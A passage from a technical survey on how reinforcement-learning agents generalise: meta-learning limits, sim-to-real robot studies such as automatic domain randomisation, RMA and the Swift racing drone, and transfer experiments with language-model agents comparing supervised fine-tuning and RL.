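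Yan and colleagues altered the examples in a separate set of runs to find out what the models used. The last column shows how often a planner using the model reached its goal.

| Examples given to the model | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
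| Right images, but each action moved to another example | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One example repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Examples from a different map helped with prediction just as much as examples from the same map, so the models were using the link between actions and results. Examples from the wrong rules were worse than no examples. An agent that changes environment without clearing its memory could therefore do worse than one that never adapts.

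More training generally made the examples more useful for prediction, but not always for planning. At the largest training budgets tested, prediction error on familiar rules kept falling while error on the new pairs rose. Giving the agent 256 examples increased the share of goals it reached by up to 46 percentage points, but by only 27 at the largest budget.

A separate experiment held back one rule at a time from a larger collection. One such rule was a gate that blocks horizontal moves in even-numbered rows. With 256 examples, overall accuracy under this rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but accuracy in the cases where the gate should have stopped the agent fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. These cases made up about 12% of the test, so the models must have been right almost every time in the rest. They had in effect adapted to a world without a gate, although their training had included similar gates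 in odd-numbered rows and in columns.

### Adaptation outside the training distribution

A common objection to meta-learning is that agents can adapt only to tasks like those they trained on. The slot machine shows why this could be true even of a perfect meta-learner. Suppose the right arm pays in only 10% of the training machines. With ten pulls, trying the right arm first earns 5.86 on average and always pulling left earns 6, so the Bayes-optimal policy never pulls the right arm. If the right arm pays in 90% of the test machines, this policy still earns 6, although trying the right arm first would earn 9.54 on average. The agent doesn't adapt because it never pulls the right arm and so can't discover when it pays.

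Zintgraf and colleagues expect that in unfamiliar tasks, VariBAD's encoder may infer the wrong belief, and its policy may act poorly on a belief it has never received. The missing tool use in AdA, the missed gate and RL²'s smaller improvement in larger mazes are all consistent with these problems.

Other results show that the limit isn't strict. AdA trained with at most six attempts but kept improving up to 13. It also used a demonstration in its first attempt, although its training had included none. Yan and colleagues' models predicted the effects of pairs of rules that had appeared only separately in training. In another of their environments, the models trained with motors at up to three times a standard force, in either direction, and the test used four times the standard force. Examples gave a small gain even outside the training range, as the models picked the correct next image out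 of 64 in 33% of cases with examples and 12% without.

Trained agents can adapt to new combinations of familiar parts and sometimes to values somewhat outside the training range, but they are unreliable when the new task needs a skill or rule that training seldom or never included. Most of the tests used tasks from the same generator as the training, so success in them is weak evidence that agents can adapt to other kinds of task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) add in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell whether large models that seem to adapt are meta-learning. A model that recognises a familiar environment from its context can look the same as one that learns a new environment.

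One way past the limit is to keep training the weights. An agent that starts from MAML can keep taking ordinary gradient steps for as long as it has data, so it can still learn an unfamiliar task, only more slowly. *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) compared policies in environments whose parameters differed from their defaults. Domain randomisation over 70% to 130% of the default values helped a great deal within that range, but not when the parameters were far outside it. Combining randomisation with a method that keeps learning in the new environment usually gave the best results.

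An agent first has to notice that its fast adaptation has failed. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest using VariBAD's decoder for this, since large prediction errors may indicate an unfamiliar task. A similar check might have worked in the gate experiment. If the 256 examples resembled the test cases, the gate had blocked the move in about 30 of them. A program that compared the model's predictions for the examples with the recorded images would probably have found that nearly all the errors were on horizontal moves in even-numbered rows.

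## Robots trained in simulation and run in the world

Yan and colleagues wrote the rule for the new gate that their world models failed to adapt to, so they knew what had changed. When a policy moves from a simulator to a physical robot, nobody has a full list of the changes. In *RMA*, a study of a walking robot, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) name three kinds of difference: the robot doesn't match its model, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators compute contact forces and soft surfaces poorly. Roboticists call the combined difference the *reality gap*, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its sources and remedies.

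The observations and dynamics change together, and each change can make the other worse. If a drone flies faster than its simulator predicted, its camera images blur more. Its position estimate then drifts, and it steers using the wrong position. Researchers have tried to prepare policies for such effects by training them on a wider range of simulators, inferring the physics during the run, and correcting the simulator with real measurements.

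### A robot hand and automatic domain randomisation

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a team at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the policy only carried out the steps. Each step either rotated the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Three cameras tracked the cube, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most experiments sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

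*Automatic domain randomisation* (ADR) starts with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand, and widens the parameter ranges during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. It repeatedly picks one parameter, fixes it at one end of its current range, draws the others at random and runs the policy. After enough runs at that end, it averages the number of successes. ADR moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one. For example, if the policy still succeeds with the heaviest cube in the range, later training includes slightly heavier ones.

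The team measured the breadth of randomisation as the average logarithm of the d ranges, from φᵢᴸ to φᵢᴴ:

breadth = (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

An increase of 0.7 means that the ranges are about twice as wide on average. The team used a simpler task to test whether wider ranges help. In this task, the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block or ran out of time. The table shows average successes over 500 simulated and 10 real trials.

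| Policy | Breadth | Simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original test | not listed | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Earlier policy, repeated later | not listed | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, equal training time | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest training | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained with manually chosen ranges and the ADR policy trained for the same amount of time used the same network and settings. They did about equally well in the simulator, but the ADR policy had five times as many successes on the real hand. The simulator test used the manually chosen ranges, so it tested the first policy in its own training environment and did not predict that policy's failure on hardware. The longest-trained policy did best, but the team also gave it more computing power and changed its network over several months, so the breadth of its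 ranges alone may not explain its lead.

The team accidentally ran a related-environment test on the earlier policy. They tested the same weights before and after changing several parts of the hand, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips. Successes on the real hand fell by almost four fifths, but the result doesn't show which change caused the drop.

Each trial with the cube started from a solved cube and followed a fixed scrambling sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving it. The best policy, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. When it also relied on the cameras for the face angles, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. A 20% chance of completing all 43 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step, if all steps are equally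 hard. With only ten trials, the true chance of finishing could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Randomised training images were essential for the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. Without them, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With them, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several rotations and flips each time, but the team didn't count failures in these tests. It then measured failures in 10,000 simulated trials, disabling a random joint after ten flips in some of them. Failures rose sharply after the joint was disabled and then declined as the policy's memory adjusted, but performance remained slightly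 worse than in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The robot hand's policy had to learn by itself to use its memory. Kumar and colleagues instead built a separate module to infer the physics and tested it on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers, e, that describe the current conditions: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local ground height. An encoder μ compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action. PPO trains the encoder and policy together, so z comes to contain whatever information about the physics helps the robot walk.

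A real robot can't measure e. In the second phase, an *adapter* therefore learns to estimate z from the last half second of motion:

ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions)

The adapter can estimate z because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the physics. Under a heavy load, a knee may lag behind its command. The simulator can compute the correct z, so ordinary supervised learning can reduce the error ‖ẑ − z‖². During data collection, the simulated robot walks using the adapter's estimates, which are poor at first, so the data include stumbles that a policy with the correct z would rarely produce.

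A heavier payload and weaker motors might slow the legs in the same way, and the policy may need the same correction for both, so the adapter doesn't need to identify every physical quantity. The table shows success rates in simulated tests with slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training, such as payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

| Method | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true z | 76.2% |
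| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Adapter that estimates e instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adapter switched off | 52.1% |

On the physical robot, Kumar and colleagues usually ran five trials per indoor task, but stopped after two if a method failed badly. With RMA, the robot crossed foam and a mattress in every trial, stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90%. Outdoors, it never failed on sand or mud, and it succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement or pebbles. Its training had included uneven ground but no stairs, soft ground or vegetation. It also carried up to 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training. The robot had no camera, and some of its failures came from sudden drops on stairs or rocks that blocked several legs.

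With the adapter switched off, the robot rarely fell under payloads above 8 kg but stopped moving forward. This shows that RMA's policy needs its adapter, but the comparison probably overstates RMA's advantage over ordinary training, because the policy had learned to rely on z. In simulation, RMA outperformed the policy without its adapter by 21 percentage points, but outperformed domain randomisation by only 11. Kumar and colleagues left domain randomisation out of the hardware tests to avoid damaging the robot.

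### A racing drone and a corrected simulator

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, corrected the simulator instead of randomising its physics. Their drone, Swift, estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, and a small network turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. They first trained the network in simulation with PPO for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.

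The researchers then flew this policy on the real race track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone's exact position. They compared the true positions with the drone's own estimates, and the real accelerations with the simulated ones. The errors in the position estimates were partly random, so the researchers modeled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible error patterns. The acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so a correction based on the five most similar recorded moments was enough. The researchers added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of flights and corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

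Swift raced against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying more slowly. The drones had the same weight and propulsion, but Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, while the pilots had faster cameras.

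Swift had trained with data from the track on which it raced, so this was not a zero-shot test by Kirk and colleagues' definition. Swift's success shows that under a minute of real flight can be enough to correct a good simulator for one track. The gate detector relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Swift also couldn't observe its opponent, and it hadn't trained to recover after a crash, while human pilots can often keep flying.

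In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, a policy trained with domain randomisation couldn't finish a lap, while Swift's method always did. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since only Swift's method used real data. Later drones trained with randomisation have raced well. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) used it to train one network that flew two physically different racing drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. *MonoRace* (2026) used very strong randomisation to train networks that beat human pilots, and its most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights.

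### Adapters outside their training range

An adapter like RMA's learns only from physics it meets in training, so its output may be useless elsewhere. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, added a fallback. Their adapter receives random numbers as an extra input and makes eight estimates of z with different draws. Training makes the estimates agree for familiar motion, but nothing makes them agree for unfamiliar motion, so their variance σ² indicates how uncertain the adapter is. The policy receives

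ẑ = (1 − α)·z_rob + α·(average estimate), with α = exp(−β·max(σ² − δ, 0))

Here z_rob is a list of zeros that stands for "unknown physics". Queeney and colleagues choose δ and β so that α is 1 for the least uncertain 90% of familiar cases and falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile of uncertainty. When σ² is halfway between its values at the 90th and 99th percentiles, α is 0.1, so the policy relies mostly on the fallback.

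The policy has to learn what to do when it receives zeros. Some simulators therefore supply the true z during training, while others supply z_rob and add an adversary that pushes the robot, much as in RARL. All training took place on flat, solid ground, with at most 3 kg of added mass. The table compares GRAM with other methods on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and on the physical robot's hardest tasks. The simulator scores range from 0 to 1.

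| Method | Familiar physics | Moderate change | Large change | Hard tasks on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 15 of 15 |
| Adversarial training alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 12 of 15 |
| Adapter without a fallback | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 of 15 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 | not tested |
| GRAM's training without the fallback rule | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 | not tested |

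"Large change" included 9 kg of added mass, 10-degree slopes, 10 cm bumps and a frozen joint. The hardware experiment was unusually systematic. It tested three methods in seven conditions, with five 6-metre walks for each combination, or 105 in total. In four moderate conditions, the robot reached the goal every time with every method, and GRAM was fastest, averaging 8.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for adversarial training and 9.4 for the ordinary adapter. The three hard conditions were a 9 kg payload, a slippery whiteboard and a ramp that led onto foam. The ordinary adapter often failed when the surface changed mid-walk. With adversarial training, the robot walked with a wide, cautious gait and sometimes got stuck.

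GRAM's advantage over the ordinary adapter is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference between 15 and 12 successes could easily be due to chance. In simulation, most of the gain under large changes appears to come from the mixed training, because the same training without the fallback rule scored 0.55. The ordinary adapter's poor result doesn't contradict RMA's success outdoors, since Kumar and colleagues had trained on uneven ground with wider payload ranges. When Queeney and colleagues extended the training range to 9 kg, the ordinary adapter did best in a simulated test with that load.

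Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, train the encoder and adapter together. RMA freezes its encoder before training the adapter, so a developer has to choose which version to freeze. In SPARC, the adapter learns to match an encoder that is still changing. The policy that uses the adapter also controls the agent during training, so it can learn from the situations its own mistakes produce.

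All of SPARC's tests were in software. The main ones used the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with about 400 cars for training and the 100 or so most unusual ones kept for testing. The table shows the percentage of test cars with which each method completed a lap.

| Information available in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
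| Observation and recent history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| The same, with RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| The same, with SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and true car data | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

SPARC did better than RMA on the two harder tracks. On the Nürburgring, RMA completed laps with only 88% of its training cars, so part of its deficit there comes from weaker learning rather than weaker generalisation. The policy given the true car data did worst on the other two tracks, probably because an unusual car produces input values far from any in training.

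In another experiment, Grooten and colleagues trained policies on one car, varying its power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal, and tested them between 50% and 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC finished a lap in 99.9% of settings and RMA in 99.2%. The game's developers also updated its physics, which provided the closest test to a move onto hardware. Grooten and colleagues didn't know the exact changes, and had trained the policies only on the old version. SPARC still completed laps with more than 95% of the unseen cars on Grand Valley. On simulated robots in stronger wind than in training, SPARC had the highest average return on two of three tasks, though one of those leads was well within the variation between runs. Grooten and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

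### Field results with counted failures

A successful run outdoors is direct evidence that a policy can cope with differences between the simulation and the world that nobody modelled, because the real ground, motors and sensors include all of them at once. Since the differences occur together, the run doesn't show which ones mattered. The evidence is stronger if the researchers made many runs and counted the failures.

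In *RPL* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid made ten attempts at a course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones, where a single misstep ended the attempt. It completed three of five attempts without a load and three of five with a 2 kg load, but these are too few to rule out a large effect of the load. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers tried 47 times to kick over a standing Tiangong 3.0 humanoid. It stayed up five times and fell 34 times with its policy still running. The other eight times, the robot's hardware protection triggered immediately, a problem that getting better at standing up again would not fix.

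*Around the World* (2026) tested a 270 g four-legged robot by dropping or throwing it, sometimes upside down. In 24 of 30 trials, the robot was walking stably within five seconds of landing. The six failures included a motor that shut down, a dislodged battery contact and a slipped drive belt. Simulators rarely model such faults, and a policy may have no action that corrects them.

Long runs without a fall can be weaker evidence than these success rates. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid covered 1.3 km of stairs, platforms, rough ground and grass in 40 minutes without a misstep. If falls happen at a constant average rate, zero falls in 40 minutes is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.5 per hour, at 95% confidence. For *ReLoco*'s ten minutes of outdoor walking and running without a fall, the limit is 18 per hour. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes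 a test fleet of its four-legged Spot robots that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week. At one fall per 100 hours, such a fleet would have about 20 falls a week, enough to compare two versions of a policy.

Researchers also choose which results to report. *MonoRace*'s 88.4% comes from the most reliable of several networks, so it probably overstates how well another network trained the same way would do. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports four minutes of continuous walking over stairs and flat ground, and runs at 2.5 metres per second, but the humanoid used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stop to switch between them. Its results therefore don't show that one policy can handle all three tasks.

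According to Xinhua (2026), only 6 of 20 teams finished the first humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in 2025. A year later the winning robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. These results depend on the whole machine, including its battery, motors and navigation, so they are weak evidence of how well a learned policy generalises.

### Changing one thing on a physical robot

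Some hardware tests isolate the effect of one factor. *Around the World* tested a robot with four shapes of printed feet on four surfaces, with three trials of each combination, and measured how far the robot's speed was from the commanded speed. The average error was 0.058 metres per second with rounded feet, which the policy had trained with, and about 0.09 with each of the three unfamiliar shapes. The policy and the rest of the robot stayed the same, so foot shape is the most likely cause of the difference.

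In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), researchers sanded a robot's rubber feet until they slipped, gave it unstable footholds and put errors into its map of the ground. They ran five trials for each problem. They then varied the size of the map error in simulation, where over 90% of landings succeeded with errors from −5 to 12 cm.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) tested how changes to a four-legged robot's sensors and training affected its performance. The robot still climbed 22.5 cm steps in 80% of trials without the system that estimates its position from camera images, but it performed noticeably worse without its depth sensor. A policy trained with less randomisation performed best in simulation but poorly on the real robot, similar to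 the result with hand-chosen ranges in OpenAI's block experiment.

Physical trials are slow and can break the robot, so most of these studies ran only three to ten per condition. With five trials each, a standard two-sided test detects a difference only if one condition has at least four more successes than the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70%, researchers would need about 60 trials per condition.

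## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The robots in those hardware tests mostly learned in a simulator from random weights, so their policies could do little that they hadn't practised there. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, and it can often make progress in an environment it has never tried. For example, one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 67 out of 100 on a set of grid-world tasks before any reinforcement learning. Tests in related environments therefore also need the starting model's score, to show whether training in one environment raised or lowered the score in another.

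### Text as observation and action

A language-model agent observes text or images, such as a web page, an error message or a customer's reply. Its actions are text, such as a search query or a command to a *tool* (a program the agent can call). The dynamics are how tools and users respond. The model's input includes the history of the episode, which serves as its memory.

A contextual MDP requires the set of actions to stay the same. For a language-model agent it formally does, because the agent can write any text and the environment determines what the text does. If a navigation program stops accepting "west" and starts accepting "left", its dynamics have changed. The prompt usually lists the new commands, so the agent is given the context and the test measures whether its policy uses it. "Zero-shot" is a weaker guarantee for a language model than for a robot, because the model's pretraining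 text may have included descriptions of the test game.

Developers adapt language models with two main methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the weights to make example answers y* to prompts x more probable, by minimising −log π(y* | x). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this stage as teaching the model a format and the basis of following instructions. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them.

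Several of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

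### Changed card rules and directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images. In its card game, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task set in real cities, the model follows written directions to a destination. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

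The researchers also changed what the model saw. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. In each comparison, they started with a model that had some supervised fine-tuning, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks. For the new direction commands, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

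| Task and change | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | More supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

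Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row, and further supervised fine-tuning lowered it in every row. The text navigation result is the most striking because supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated the starting model's existing ability to use the new commands. If errors were independent, the rise in per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% would increase the chance of completing a ten-step route from 12% to 42%.

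The gains in the card game with new values were much smaller, and even the better model failed about 85% of the time. Part of the gain depended on a checking program that reported what was wrong with an answer and let the model try again. With the same computing budget, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points when the model had ten attempts per game, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

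Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting model. Without any supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checking program couldn't score, and every run failed. When the model had already had too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule.

### Why supervised fine-tuning failed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to the training prompts. They tested Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these words with numbers, letters or random symbols.

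After supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, Qwen solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. In a test designed to find out why, the prompt told the model to use numbers for the moves, but the game accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it still knew how to play and was ignoring the instruction.

The training data did not discourage the agent from ignoring the instruction, because ignoring an instruction that never changes does not hurt training performance. Similarly, in observational overfitting, an agent can rely on the background without performing worse in training.

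To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the instruction, picking four random words as names for the moves in each training example and listing them in the prompt. They also tried adding *reasoning traces*, which is step-by-step working included in the example answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles Qwen solved, averaged over three sets of renamed moves and three harder kinds of puzzle.

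| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grids or more boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 39 |
| Supervised, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 |
| Supervised, reasoning traces | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| Supervised, both | 100 | 98 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 27 |

Varied prompts almost solved the problem of renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required reasoning traces. In the card game, varied prompts barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. Qwen succeeded 6% of the time when trained on bare answers and 7% when the prompts were varied. Training on reasoning traces raised the success rate to 86%, and combining them with varied prompts raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. Fixed prompts therefore can't fully explain the failures after training on bare answers. Varied prompts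 did help when face cards counted as 5 or 7, so the model may have had trouble calculating with 11, 12 and 13, which its training games had not included.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues list no separate reinforcement learning run with varied prompts, so the supervised model's data may have given it an advantage. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, which suggests it hadn't finished learning the game.

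Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the amount and source of the data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks, in subjects such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse when it followed the common practice of using one correct solution per problem.

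But reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts per problem, so Hou and colleagues built larger supervised data sets to match. Supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, came close to the reinforcement learning result. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts, closed the remaining gap. The researchers suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

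Training on solutions from the same model after reinforcement learning also worked better than training on solutions from a larger, stronger model. The best large data set combined 90% of the former with 10% of the latter, and gave better results than reinforcement learning itself. Hou and colleagues think larger data sets help because they include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more data used the uncommon methods more often in the tests and solved more questions with them.

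They also prove a result for a very small one-layer network in which each training question has several correct answers. Reinforcement learning makes the correct answers about equally probable, because they all earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning makes each answer as probable as it is in the training data, so the network fails at least half the time on new questions that require a method that is rare in that data.

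The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim, that supervised fine-tuning on bare answers to a fixed prompt can destroy a model's ability to follow changed instructions, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point usually preserves it. The supervised training objective isn't the cause, since it can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are more varied. However, the reasoning traces in Lin and colleagues' experiments came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, as did most of Hou and colleagues' best data. Their results show that supervised fine-tuning can copy what reinforcement learning has discovered, but not that developers can do without reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues also used question-answering benchmarks, which provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

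### Transfer between five environments

Moving an agent to a different environment is a larger change than renaming a command. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others. The five environments are WebShop (looking for a product that fits a description), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes in a version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, averaged over eight attempts per task. Bold marks the training environment.

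| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

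Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 tests in other environments, but more than 60% of the total gain came from the four tests in BabyAI, and the average gain without them was 1.7 points. Training transferred well when only the difficulty changed. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

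Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, plausibly because both environments require searching. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the starting model pasted the whole instruction into WebShop's search box, while the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details. ALFWorld was harder to transfer to, perhaps because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives the agent no hint about what to change.

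The worst result was the fall in WebShop from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute it to the agent learning to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step, which WebShop doesn't provide. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a smaller model with 3 billion parameters improved in WebShop after the same training, from 15.30 to 28.36. Removing the list from BabyAI during training would test the explanation directly.

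Agents trained in several environments lost little performance in those environments. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Agents trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as agents trained on a random mixture of them.

These results mostly measure whether an agent remembers its training environments. Results were less encouraging in environments that neither stage had included. For example, adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that the better order works as a curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

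### Properties of the training environment

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which kinds of training environment least reduce an agent's performance in other environments. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban, or SciWorld, a simulated laboratory) and tested it in the other three. The starting model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so it had too few successes for reinforcement learning. They therefore first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

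Reinforcement learning from this starting point lowered the success rate in all 12 tests in other environments. For each training environment, the table compares the average drop with the average observation length in characters and the average number of steps the starting model took, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere, in percentage points |
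|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their abilities when the training environment gives them a lot of information to process and requires long plans. Realism seems to matter less. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed performance in the laboratory less than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks are much more like laboratory work.

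Four environments are too few to establish either property, as the researchers acknowledge. The second measure is also hard to interpret. The starting model failed most of the time, so its average number of steps mainly reflects how often it failed rather than how long a successful plan has to be.

Another possible explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in the training environment. Training raised the success rate by 61 percentage points in ALFWorld but by only 36 in Sokoban. To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained for twice as long in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points. The average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points but was still smaller than after ALFWorld training, so the amount learned explains only part of the difference.

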